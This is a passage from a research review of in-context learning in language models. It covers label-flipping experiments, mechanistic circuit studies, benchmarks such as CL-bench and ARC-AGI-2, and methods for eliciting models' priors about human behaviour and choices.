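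Other parts of the account have weaker support. Removing the heads that detect repeated labels changed behaviour as predicted only in Qwen. A formula for how much attention the readers give to matching labels worked for prompts with twelve examples but not eighteen. Gao and Gao also stress that the task is narrow, with two classes, short sentences, one-token labels and at most twelve examples.

In that setting, the model looks up a class it can already represent, and the researchers found no step that resembles gradient descent. The model could not use some classes however many examples the prompt contained, such as whether a word has an even number of letters or what its third letter is. None of these was easy to read from the model's activations. When the researchers inserted the missing class information by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%.

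This suggests one way pretraining could help a model learn what a person wants. To learn from three examples that a user likes considerate negotiators, a model may first need to represent the difference between considerate and inconsiderate behaviour.

### A separate route for word meaning

Labels such as "foo" tell a model nothing about the task, unlike "polite" or "stubborn" in Kwon and colleagues' experiments. Gao and Gao therefore also tried meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food" for sentences about animals and food. They ran each prompt twice, once with the labels the right way round and once with the two words exchanged. If *R* is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and *P* is the part that follows the words' ordinary meaning, then

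$$m_{\text{normal}} = R + P \qquad\text{and}\qquad m_{\text{exchanged}} = R - P$$

For Qwen, the two margins were 5.40 and 0.35 nats, which gives an *R* of about 2.9 and a *P* of about 2.5. The examples and the words' meaning therefore had nearly equal influence and almost cancelled out when they conflicted.

Word meaning influences the answer from outside the circuit, which is the most important result for Kwon and colleagues' explanation. The same kinds of heads as before carried the part of the answer that followed the demonstrations. Much of the influence of word meaning seemed to depend on the model's MLPs, the components in each layer that process every position separately. Demonstrations and prior knowledge thus affect the answer partly through different components. If this also holds for expectations about people, researchers might be able to weaken a model's prior without impairing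 its ability to learn from examples.

However, the separation is incomplete, because some of the brakes also reduce the influence of word meaning. Meaningful labels also involved many more readers, so Gao and Gao had to expand their set of heads. One of their tests is also weaker than it appears. Removing most of the MLPs lowered Qwen's margin by 3.8 nats with meaningful labels and 1.1 with arbitrary ones, but the margin was also more than three times as large with meaningful labels.

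Across four Qwen3 base models, both parts grew with model size, but the influence of the demonstrations grew faster. *R* and *P* were both about 1.1 nats at 0.6 billion weights, and were 3.9 and 2.9 nats at 8 billion. The balance between demonstrations and prior knowledge therefore changed with size, although every model had the same kinds of components.

Gao and Gao also tested the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. Both parts were about two and a half times as large as in the base model, so in this case tuning strengthened the model's use of examples and its use of word meaning by about the same proportion. This makes it less safe to assume that tuning mainly adds knowledge, though it doesn't settle what OpenAI's tuning did to text-davinci-002.

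### Copying an example or combining what the prompt defines

The foo and bar task only requires a model to retrieve a label. Learning what someone wants may require it to combine several things it has been shown separately. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested this with made-up words. Here is a shortened prompt that follows their pattern:

```
small tib = tib-ka
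big rund = rund-mo
one vesk = vesk-lin
many jop = jop-tu
small one hax = hax-ka-lin
small many pell = pell-ka-tu
big one drif = drif-mo-lin
big many wug =
```

The ending for "big" is "mo" and the ending for "many" is "tu", so the right answer is "wug-mo-tu". A model that imitates the closest example, "big one", produces "wug-mo-lin" instead. Every prompt uses new words and endings, so the model can't have memorised the answer.

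Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the copied answer and the right one in 17 models from the Pythia, OLMo-2, Qwen and Gemma families. The copied answer was clearly more probable in six models and the right answer in eight, while three fell in between. Size did not explain the split, since Pythia-12B copied while Qwen3-1.7B gave the right answer. When the models had to write the word without a list of options, those that favoured the copied answer were right on at most 5% of prompts, and those that favoured the right answer on 30% to 93%.

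The researchers then blocked attention to particular words in the prompt and found that Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-8B were using the same prompt in different ways. Blocking the last ending of the closest example made Pythia-2.8B rank the right answer above the copied one, while Qwen3-8B ranked the copied answer higher when the blocked word was "many" in the question (or whichever word named the requested value).

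To see how this develops, Yang and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its pretraining:

| Training tokens | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 11 billion | Repeats the made-up word from the question |
| 76 billion | Usually gives the right ending for the first feature (small or big) |
| 224 billion | Writes combinations shown in the prompt about half the time |
| 338 billion | Usually gives the right ending for the second feature (one or many) |
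| 336 to 630 billion | The word in the question comes to affect the answer more than the closest example does |
| About 1.5 trillion | Picks the right unseen combination from four options more often than chance |
| About 3.6 trillion | Writes the right unseen combination on 15% of prompts |

The model's answers therefore came to depend mainly on the question long before its accuracy rose above chance, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed this change. The threshold in the last row is low, since even at 3.6 trillion tokens the model usually failed to write the right word.

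This order does not always hold. On a version of the task that used short codes instead of made-up words, OLMo-2-7B passed the last two thresholds at 143 and 131 billion tokens, before it could reliably write the combinations it had been shown. Yang and colleagues examined 16 other training runs. Only four ended with accuracy clearly above chance, and two of those met every criterion for the order in the table.

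They also tried to teach SmolLM2-1.7B the missing skill by continuing its training with 3% of the data made up of synthetic documents that define endings and then ask about them. The model soon learned to write the right forms almost every time. In tests on larger models, similar training did not improve performance on other tasks that involve combining rules. Exercises in using newly defined terms raised SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy at classifying questions with made-up labels by 17.6 points but did not change its performance on the word endings.

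A model can therefore be good at one kind of in-context learning and poor at another. Suppose a user's examples show that she is firm about price with strangers and relaxed about delivery dates with friends. A model that copies the closest example could do well in similar situations but poorly when it has to negotiate price with a friend, which the examples don't cover.

### Open-ended tasks and expectations about people

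Most of this work uses tasks with one correct word, which makes it possible to measure how much each head contributes. In a negotiation, many moves are acceptable, and a head that matters for one sentence may not matter for the next. The models studied had at most 13 billion weights, so the circuits in much larger models could also be different.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, studied longer answers in which a model had to follow a rule or stay faithful to evidence in the prompt. They ran each prompt in two versions, with different rules or evidence, and recorded how the model's activations changed. Adding this difference back restored the original behaviour in 98% of cases for rules and 81% for evidence, averaged across three models. But in normal use, a model could contain the relevant information and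 still write an answer that didn't reflect it. The information had to have enough influence at the words where the answer could go either way.

Finding a user's wishes in a model's activations would therefore not show that the model will act on them, and finding an expectation about people would not show that the expectation is accurate. None of these studies compared a model's expectations with what people do, and the priors they examined were about the meanings of words.

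Researchers could apply patching to two prompts with the same numbers and the same pattern of rejections, one about offers of money and the other about parcels. If the model's predictions differed, copying activations between the prompts could show which parts of the model carry its expectations about people. Researchers could then remove those parts and test whether the model needs more examples to learn the pattern.

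## Prompt tests: what the examples add to what the model already knew

A model can use the examples in a prompt to identify which task to do from those it already knows (task recognition), or to learn an input-output rule that it did not already have (task learning). Researchers can separate the two by changing the examples and seeing how the answers change. This doesn't require looking inside the model, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret.

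### One prompt with four sets of labels

A prompt might contain four film reviews, each followed by a label, and then a fifth review, "I laughed all the way home", for the model to label. The researcher changes the labels but keeps the reviews the same.

| Review in the prompt | Correct labels | Random labels | Flipped labels | Meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever and beautifully acted | positive | negative | negative | foo |
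| Two hours I won't get back | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| The best thing I've seen all year | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| Dull from start to finish | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| *Answer from recognition alone* | positive | positive | positive | a guess |
| *Answer from the pairings alone* | positive | a guess | negative | foo |

With correct labels, recognition and learning lead to the same answer, so an ordinary few-shot score doesn't show which one the model used. Flipped, random or meaningless labels help separate them. A model that only recognises the task identifies the texts as film reviews and the possible answers as "positive" and "negative". It labels a favourable review "positive" however the prompt pairs reviews with labels, but has to guess when the labels are "foo" and "bar". A model that relied only on the pairings would follow flipped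 or meaningless labels as easily as correct ones, but would have no basis for answering if the labels were random.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues tested the effect of random labels on several models, the largest of which was GPT-3. They used 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Taking the example texts from an unrelated source could lower them by up to 16 points, as could replacing the labels with random English words. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to format them.

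A year later, in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues flipped the labels on the examples in the prompt. They scored answers by the labels' ordinary meaning, so a model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would get 0%. Small models scored about the same as before. Large models fell far below the 50% expected from guessing, and OpenAI's code-davinci-002 dropped from about 90% to 22.5%. Large models also did better than small ones when the labels were meaningless.

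Models seemed to barely use the labels in Min and colleagues' results, but Wei and colleagues found that large models used them even when the labels contradicted the plain meaning of the words.

### Why both results can be true

Part of the answer is that random and flipped labels are different kinds of evidence. Imagine a Bayesian learner that considers two readings of the prompt, ordinary labelling and reversed labelling, and starts out thinking the ordinary one 1,000 times as likely. It allows for mistakes by assuming that 20% of labels are wrong. Each label that fits the ordinary reading then favours it by 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, and each label that contradicts it counts 4 to 1 the other way. After *n* labels, *k* of which contradict the ordinary reading, the odds are

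$$\frac{p(\text{ordinary} \mid \text{prompt})}{p(\text{reversed} \mid \text{prompt})} = 1000 \times 4^{\,n-2k}$$

Five flipped labels are just enough to make the learner favour the reversed reading, and after 16 it is nearly certain of that reading. With 16 random labels, about eight fit and eight don't, so the odds stay about the same. The learner favours the reversed reading only if at least 11 of the 16 labels are wrong, which happens by chance in about one prompt in ten. So a learner that uses every label can still give mostly the same answers when the labels are random. Min and colleagues' result shows that the models had strong expectations about what the labels meant, but it doesn't show that they ignored the pairings.

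Accuracy can also miss a loss of confidence. A sensible learner that sees random labels should suspect that they have little to do with the reviews, so it would still favour "positive" for a glowing review, but less confidently. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), Kossen and colleagues looked for this effect by examining the models' probabilities as well as their answers. They found that predictions almost always depended on the labels in the prompt. The models could even learn which of two researchers had written a private message, a task they can't have met in pretraining. But they had trouble fully overcoming their preferences from pretraining when the labels contradicted those preferences.

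The size of the models matters too. Most of the models Min and colleagues tested had 13 billion weights or fewer, while the effect Wei and colleagues found was clearest in much larger ones. In 2023, Pan and colleagues compared task recognition and task learning directly in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They used random labels to measure recognition and abstract labels, such as numbers and letters, to measure learning. Small models could already recognise tasks, and this ability did not improve much with more weights or more examples, whereas task learning improved with both.

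That largely reconciles the results, though the "task learning" here is quite limited. A model that learns to write "foo" after pleasant reviews can already recognise pleasant reviews and only has to learn a new label for them, as in Gao and Gao's label-reading circuit.

The effect of instruction tuning is less clear. Wei and colleagues found that it strengthened models' use of what labels mean more than their ability to learn new pairings. In Gao and Gao's single comparison, the influence of word meaning and of the demonstrations grew by about the same proportion. If Wei and colleagues' result is more typical, a tuned model should quickly learn what an ordinary user wants but take longer with someone who uses familiar words in an unfamiliar way.

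### Does it help to add hundreds of examples?

Most of these experiments used no more than a few dozen examples per prompt, because older models could not take in more. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues gave hundreds or thousands of examples to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts up to a million tokens. One of their tests flipped the labels in a task on the sentiment of financial news. With a few examples, the model did much worse on the flipped labels than on the normal ones, but with hundreds it did nearly as well.

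The idealised learner above needs five flipped labels to overcome a prior of 1,000 to 1, and ten for a prior of a million to 1. A model that needs hundreds either starts with an extraordinarily strong prior or learns much less from each example than Bayes' rule allows. Someone with unusual wishes can probably teach them to the model eventually, but labelling hundreds of examples is the kind of work that Kwon and colleagues wanted to spare their users.

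Agarwal and colleagues also filled prompts with problems but left out the solutions, and this helped on some difficult reasoning tasks too. With no answers to learn from, the model must have gained by drawing on abilities it already had. More examples can therefore improve recognition too, although Pan and colleagues saw a flat trend on simpler tasks.

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), however, concluded in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* that language models are effective few-shot learners but not many-shot ones, because they struggle to integrate long contexts. In their many-shot setting, a model has to learn from a record of past interactions, which may be harder to use than a list of labelled sentences.

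Hu and colleagues also had Qwen2.5 models of four sizes play six competitive games, such as poker and Stratego, with and without a written description of the rules and good strategies. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, played worse in every game when it had the description, while the 14- and 32-billion versions usually played better. Hu and colleagues concluded that the ability to use concepts emerges with scale, but in another of their experiments the larger model benefited less. On six sets of logic and planning problems, hints raised accuracy by an average of about 3 points for a model with 7 billion weights and only about 1 point for one with 72 billion. The 72-billion model had written the hints itself, so it presumably knew most of what was in them. How much a prompt helps depends on how well the model can use it and how much of it the model didn't already know.

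*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) concludes that in-context learning is learning by the mathematical definition, but that it generalises poorly. De Wynter tested models on formal problems such as deciding whether a string of digits contains an even number of ones. As the number of examples grew, the choice of model and the wording of the prompt mattered less. But accuracy differed widely between formally similar problems, and the models were sensitive to test cases unlike the examples, especially when they wrote out their reasoning. De Wynter argues that the models pick up regularities in the prompt, which may or may not match the general rule. A model that had learned a user's bargaining style from negotiations over books and hats might therefore fail when negotiating a salary.

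Other evidence suggests that models generalise fairly well from information in a prompt compared with fine-tuning. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, also from 2025, Lampinen and colleagues taught a model invented facts, either by placing them in the prompt or by fine-tuning its weights on them. For example, a model told that glimps weigh more than sorks might be tested on whether sorks weigh less than glimps. The words are nonsense so that the model can't rely on knowledge from pretraining. Given the same information, the model generally drew such inferences more flexibly from the prompt, though fine-tuning did better when the facts belonged to a larger structure of connected knowledge. Fine-tuning also worked better when Lampinen and colleagues added inferences the model had made in context to the training data. The study tested facts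 rather than preferences, but its results give some support to Kwon and colleagues' choice to put a user's examples in the prompt instead of training on them.

### CL-bench: learning from unfamiliar documents

Labelling tasks are small, and most of them draw on things the models already know. In February 2026, Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University released a much harder test, CL-bench, which has 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts. Each context is a document or set of documents containing knowledge that models should not have from pretraining. Experts invented material for some contexts, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and altered real material for others. For the rest, they chose subjects so new or specialised that little about them would be in the training data. A context and its tasks took about 20 hours to write.

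Dou and colleagues distinguish this "context learning" from in-context learning, which they associate with picking up simple patterns from a few examples. Under the broader definition, which includes instructions and reference material in the prompt, context learning is a demanding form of in-context learning.

Ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. When the researchers withheld the context from a model, it solved less than 1%, so hardly any of the successes can come from recognising a familiar task and recalling the answer.

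| Type of context | Example | Average input, in tokens | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Law of a fictional country | 8,300 | 25% | 18% |
| Rule systems | A new programming language | 12,200 | 24% | 17% |
| Procedures | A product manual | 8,500 | 24% | 19% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | Measurements from an experiment | 16,700 | 18% | 12% |

Tasks in the bottom row require a model to find patterns in data or work within a simulated environment. Dou and colleagues report an average score of 11.8% on these tasks and conclude that models are worse at inducing a law from data than at applying one stated in the context. This would matter for learning people's wishes, because users usually don't state the rule behind their choices, and a model would have to infer it from the choices themselves.

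The more detailed results don't support the conclusion very well. On contexts made up of experimental data, where inducing a law is most clearly the task, GPT-5.1 scored 31.1%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26.9%, and GPT-5.2 scored 22.2%, all higher than their overall scores. Observational records and simulations lowered the category's score. These contexts are also the longest on average, and every model did worse as inputs grew longer.

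### Near misses

Strict marking is a big reason the scores are so low. Experts wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria for each task, and an answer has to meet all of them to pass. If the criteria were independent, a model that met 96% of them would still fail about half of the tasks.

One task involves the manual for a fleet of delivery drones. The user wants to send hazardous material in gusting wind and asks the model to skip the safety checks by calling a function that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, but the alternative it wrote left out the function for requesting airspace, which the manual requires, and didn't fill in which drone to use or where to send it. The response met two of the four criteria, so it scored zero.

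When Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 for *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, it met 76% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. It failed 281 tasks by a single criterion, and passing those would have raised its score to about 37%. Three quarters of the criteria it missed in those 281 tasks concerned local requirements, such as a prescribed label, a fixed order of steps or a check required by the document, rather than the facts of the answer.

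The user's question alone was enough to infer only 23% of these local requirements, and almost all of the rest were somewhere in the context. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods for retrieving relevant passages or checking answers, and none raised the score by as much as one point. They then had the model list the requirements before answering, check its draft against the list and revise the draft. GPT-5.1's score rose to 28.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 16.1% to 22.3%. Giving the model a list from another task lowered its score below the starting point, so the content of the list mattered, not just the extra work.

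The model could find most of the requirements when told to look for them, so it had more trouble applying information than taking it in. An assistant that learns from its user would face the same difficulty, because people tend to mention a requirement once, in passing, and expect it to hold from then on.

There are reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. GPT-5.1 marked all the answers, including its own. Dou and colleagues report that its marking agreed with two other models over 90% of the time and was over 90% accurate in a human check of 100 answers. These rates are less reassuring than they look, because about three quarters of GPT-5.1's answers fail and about three quarters of its individual criteria pass, so a marker that always gave the same verdict could reach roughly 75% agreement. The researchers also didn't test any people. A specialist reading one of these documents for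 the first time might miss a criterion or two as well, and without that comparison we can't tell how poor a score of 23.7% is.

Later results are not much higher. *From Context to Skills* (2026) reports that extracting reusable skills from each context raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1% to 25.8% and GPT-5.2's from 18.2% to 21.4%. A newer model, MiniMax M3, scores 20.5% on LLM Stats' *CL-bench* leaderboard, where it is the only entry. Three groups have measured GPT-5.1 without any special method and got 21.1%, 22.6% and 23.7%, so small differences between papers mean little. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1 several times, so these scores may understate what its current models can do.

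*CL-bench Life* (2026), a follow-up, comes closer to testing whether models can learn about a particular person. Its 405 tasks are based on records of everyday life, including group chats, personal archives and traces of what people did. The best of ten models solved 19.3%, and the average was 13.8%. Models don't seem to do better here than with the laws of an invented country, although one might expect them to if a good prior about human behaviour were enough to make sense of somebody's life from fragments. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, and the models may have understood the people well enough but lost track of who said what.

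### ARC-AGI-2: inferring a rule from a few pairs

The results are very different on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A single rule, such as "fill each closed shape with the colour of the dot inside it", turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The designers meant each puzzle to need a new rule and no specialised knowledge. When the foundation tested the puzzles on members of the public, at least two people solved each one within two attempts.

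OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. The foundation's *GPT-5.6 Series* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. The 2025 score is now badly out of date as a measure of models' ability to learn a rule from a few examples.

Scores on the two benchmarks can move in opposite directions, which a single score for "in-context learning" would hide. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 17.6% for GPT-5.1. On CL-bench, GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, down from GPT-5.1's 23.7%. The reasoning settings were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold gain on one test and a loss on the other.

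These reasoning models also write out a long chain of intermediate text before they answer, which the models in the label experiments did not do. Min, Wei and Pan and their colleagues took the answer straight after the prompt, so the model had only one pass through its layers in which to use the examples. A reasoning model can propose a rule, apply it to the pairs in the prompt, find that it fails on the second pair and try another. Its weights stay fixed throughout, so this still counts as in-context learning, but the model does much of its reasoning in text that it adds to its own context.

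Training may account for some of the gain as well. The foundation publishes a large set of practice puzzles, and developers can generate more, so a newer model may have been trained on many similar rules. Raventós and colleagues' small networks began to solve new problems once they had trained on enough different ones, and something similar could be happening here. If so, the model would really be able to learn new rules, but perhaps only rules about coloured grids.

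Longer reasoning helped much less on CL-bench, where raising GPT-5.1's effort from low to high added only 2.5 points. A likely reason is that a model solving a grid puzzle can check whether its proposed rule reproduces the pairs. The drone manual offers no such test, so a model gets no sign that it has overlooked a requirement.

A model can use a user's examples to rule out any account of her wishes that conflicts with what she has chosen. But her choices may still fit several rules, as a single refused offer does, because nobody selected them to point to one rule the way puzzle designers select their example pairs. The model then needs some expectation about people to choose between the rules, however long it reasons.

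## Drawing out the models' expectations about people

To test whether a prior about people lets a model learn from only a few examples, researchers need to know what the model expects before it sees them. They can ask it directly. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a model gave a prior centred on equal chances of heads and tails when told that a coin was fair, and a uniform prior over the coin's bias when given no information about it. However, a model may give a sensible prior when asked but not use it to make predictions. Some of the indirect methods psychologists use to find out what people expect also work on language models.

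### A chain of guesses

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) adapted iterated learning, a method linguists first used to model how a language changes as each generation learns it from the last.

In one task, GPT-4 is given a man's age, say 60, and guesses what age he might reach. If it guesses 78, a program picks a random age between 1 and 78, say 23, and GPT-4 guesses again for a man of that age in a fresh prompt. Each prompt depends only on the previous guess. After enough rounds, the distribution of guesses should match the distribution of lifespans the model expects.

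The argument comes from Gibbs sampling, a method of drawing from the joint distribution of several unknowns by redrawing one at a time while holding the others fixed. Here the unknowns are a hypothesis *h* (the man's lifespan) and the data *d* (his current age). The program draws *d* from *p*(*d* | *h*), and the model is supposed to draw a new hypothesis *h′* from its posterior, *p*(*h′* | *d*). If *h* already follows the prior, then so does *h′*:

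$$\sum_{d} p(h' \mid d)\,p(d) = \sum_{d} p(d \mid h')\,p(h') = p(h')$$

The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible data add up to 1. As long as the chain can reach any hypothesis from any other, it approaches the prior wherever it starts.

Suppose a learner believes that 80% of negotiators are flexible and 20% are stubborn, and that flexible ones concede in 75% of rounds and stubborn ones in 25%. By Bayes' rule, a concession should make the learner 92% sure that the negotiator is flexible, and a refusal should leave it 57% sure. If the chain starts at "stubborn", the program produces a concession with probability 0.25, so the chance that the next guess is "flexible" is 0.25 × 0.92 + 0.75 × 0.57, or 66%. That chance rises to 78% for the following guess and then settles at 80%, the learner's prior.

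The method assumes that the model samples its answers from a posterior, and that the program generates data by the same rule that is implicit in those answers. Zhu and Griffiths chose rules they considered reasonable, such as picking the man's age at random from his lifespan. If the model's answers reflect a different rule, the chain could settle on a distribution other than the model's prior.

### What GPT-4's chains settled on

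Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each of several tasks that psychologists had already given to people. In the causal tasks, GPT-4 was told how many of 16 DNA fragments had a gene switched on without a certain protein, and how many of another 16 had it switched on with the protein. It then estimated the protein's effect. In the proportion task, it was given the result of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100. The remaining tasks covered men's lifespans, film takings and running times, the length of poems, the reigns of pharaohs and cake baking times.

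The results looked similar to those from people, but Zhu and Griffiths had to compare them by eye because the human data were available only as published graphs. For the everyday quantities, the most common values matched. The clearest difference was in the lengths of pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt. GPT-4's expectations were closer to the actual lengths.

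For the causal tasks, they also tested whether the prior they had found could explain new judgements by GPT-4. When the protein switched the gene on, Bayesian predictions based on this prior correlated at 0.86 with GPT-4's judgements, compared with 0.85 for a flat prior, which assumes no particular expectation. When the protein switched the gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, though the flat prior gave a slightly smaller average error. Because the flat prior did almost as well, this is only weak evidence that the chains had found the prior GPT-4 was using.

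None of these tasks requires the model to predict what a person would do or want. Film takings and baking times come closest, since takings depend on how many people buy tickets and baking times on the recipes people follow. The results make it plausible that pretraining gives a model human-like expectations about everyday quantities, but the tasks don't test its expectations about how someone will negotiate.

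### When the model gives its best guess

In the coin task, GPT-4's estimates drifted until most were close to 0% or 100% heads. Human chains show a similar pattern, so Zhu and Griffiths counted this as another match. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, asked why a language model would believe that coins almost always land on the same side. (The model was asked to evaluate "the bias in a coin", which may suggest a bent one.) Cui and Yu showed that the procedure could produce this result by itself.

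Suppose the model just scales up the count it is given, so that 7 heads in 10 becomes 70 in 100. The program then flips a coin with a 70% chance of heads ten times and might get 8 heads, or 5. The count keeps changing until it reaches 0 or 10, then stays there, because ten heads lead to an estimate of 100% and then to ten more heads. On average, a round leaves the count unchanged, so the share of chains that end at all heads equals the proportion of heads they started with, such as 30% for chains that start with 3 heads in 10. Zhu and Griffiths started their chains from coins with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. If the model only scaled up the counts, this mix would produce two roughly equal peaks, at all tails and all heads, whatever the model's prior.

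Cui and Yu's test is to change the starting point. A chain that samples from a posterior forgets where it started, so if the final distribution depends on the start, it can't be the prior. They ran the coin and lifespan tasks on six models:

| Model | Where the coin chains settled | Did the start matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails, in the proportions predicted for a model that scales up | Yes |
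| GPT-4o | Nearly always all heads | No |
| Gemma-2-2B | Nearly always all tails | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | A single peak around 50% | No |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mostly low percentages of heads | No |

GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could get stuck only at all heads. Cui and Yu therefore don't interpret its result as a belief that coins always land heads. They did not test GPT-4, so they have not shown that Zhu and Griffiths' coin result is an artefact, but their explanation fits it well. In all six models, the lifespan chains settled on similar distributions wherever they started.

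A chain can pass this test and still give the wrong prior. In the negotiator example, the true prior is 80% flexible:

| How the learner answers | After a concession | After a refusal to concede | Where the chain settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples from its posterior | "flexible" 92% of the time | "flexible" 57% of the time | 80% flexible |
| Always names the more probable type | "flexible" | "flexible" | 100% flexible |
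| Names the type that best fits the data, ignoring the prior | "flexible" | "stubborn" | 50% flexible |

None of these results depends on the starting point. The learner in the second row has the right prior and uses it, but the chain makes it look as if the learner expects no stubborn negotiators. This error would matter for Kwon and colleagues' explanation, which requires a model to expect roughly the right amount of variety among people. Stable lifespan chains are therefore better evidence about the age a model considers typical than about how much it expects lifespans to vary.

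Methods for people can depend on a similar assumption. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) points out that one such method is valid only if people choose each option in proportion to how strongly they favour it. Other evidence on coins supports the Bayesian assumption more. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models often start with biased expectations about a coin but then update them roughly as Bayes' rule requires. This partly conflicts with Falck and colleagues' results, so the assumption needs checking for each model and task.

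### Does a model use the prior it states?

*AutoElicit* compared the prior a model states with the prior it uses, on medical tasks such as predicting whether a patient has heart disease. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo how much weight each measurement should have in the prediction and how certain it was. They worded the question 100 ways and combined the answers into a stated prior. To estimate the prior the model was using, they had it make predictions for made-up patients, without any demonstrations, and worked out which weights would produce those predictions.

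The researchers measured the gap between the priors the model stated and those it used with an energy statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. It ranged from 0.15 for thyroid disease to 0.39 for urinary tract infections. The weights the model used were often close to zero, as if it had little information about which measurements mattered. But its stated priors were informative. An ordinary statistical model given those priors needed fewer labelled patients, and in a study of people with dementia it reached the same accuracy about seven months sooner than without them.

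The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5-turbo had useful knowledge but could not apply it when making predictions. Alternatively, their estimate of the prior the model was using may have been poor, since it relied on the model following an instruction to predict with a linear formula. Once the prompt included demonstrations, the model followed that instruction reliably in only two of five tasks, and its updating roughly fit Bayes' rule in only one of those two. GPT-3.5-turbo is also an old model, and newer ones may be more consistent.

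If the same gap exists for expectations about people, a model could describe considerate negotiators well when asked but make little use of that knowledge when judging an agent's behaviour. Kwon and colleagues' explanation depends on the prior the model uses in those judgements.

### Predicting which gamble people take

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models' expectations about human choices against records of real ones. They used 9,831 problems from choices13k, a large collection of decisions between two gambles. A typical problem offers $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people answered each problem.

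A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. In this research, the rational choice is the gamble with the higher expected value. People depart from this rule in well-known ways. For example, they tend to take risks for a small chance of a prize but avoid them when the chance of winning is moderate or high.

The researchers asked models to predict what a participant would choose, what share of participants would choose each gamble, and what the model itself would choose. The three versions gave similar results. These are the correlations for the first version when the models wrote out their reasoning:

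| | With people's actual choices | With the rational choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

Every model predicted that people would follow the rational rule more closely than they did, and the GPT-4 models overestimated this the most. The larger models still predicted people's choices better than the rule, whose correlation with those choices is only 0.48. So when these models' predictions departed from the rule, they tended to do so in the same direction as people's choices, which shows that the models had some accurate knowledge of how people choose.

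Writing out the reasoning may encourage this error, because it leads the model to calculate expected values. When GPT-4-Turbo answered immediately, the correlation between its predictions and the rational choice dropped to 0.41, but the correlation with people's choices also fell slightly, to 0.60. Its immediate answers seemed to mix rational predictions with others that ignored the probabilities. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose. These predictions were less rational and closer to people's actual choices, which suggests that the model could represent less rational choices but did not expect people to make them.

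### Judging what a choice reveals

Liu and colleagues also tested the models on the reverse problem, working out what people want from what they choose. In an experiment by the psychologist Alan Jern and colleagues, people ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet, X. For example, taking X instead of two other sweets is stronger evidence than taking X when nothing else is on offer.

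Psychologists often model such judgements by assuming that people usually, but not always, pick the option they value most. If *U* is the total value that a person places on an option, the probability that she chooses option *j* is

$$p(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

Someone who values X at 2 and the other two sweets at 1 in total would then take X about 73% of the time. We can use Bayes' rule to infer a person's probable values from their choice. The formula for predicting choices from values is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann considered necessary for inferring what people want.

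The human rankings correlated at 0.98 with the predictions of rational models based on this formula. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, its rankings correlated at 0.95 with the best of these models and 0.97 with the human rankings. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, its rankings correlated at 0.87 with the human rankings but only 0.74 with the best rational model. Where people's judgements differed from the rational model's predictions, GPT-4o's tended to agree with people's.

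Liu and colleagues concluded that the models, like people, mistakenly treat others as more rational than they are. The evidence for this similarity is indirect, because nobody asked people to predict others' choices between the gambles in choices13k. The sweets experiment doesn't show that assuming rationality is a mistake, because it has no record of how much the choosers really liked X. The assumption may be close to correct for such simple choices.

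### Newer models and other games

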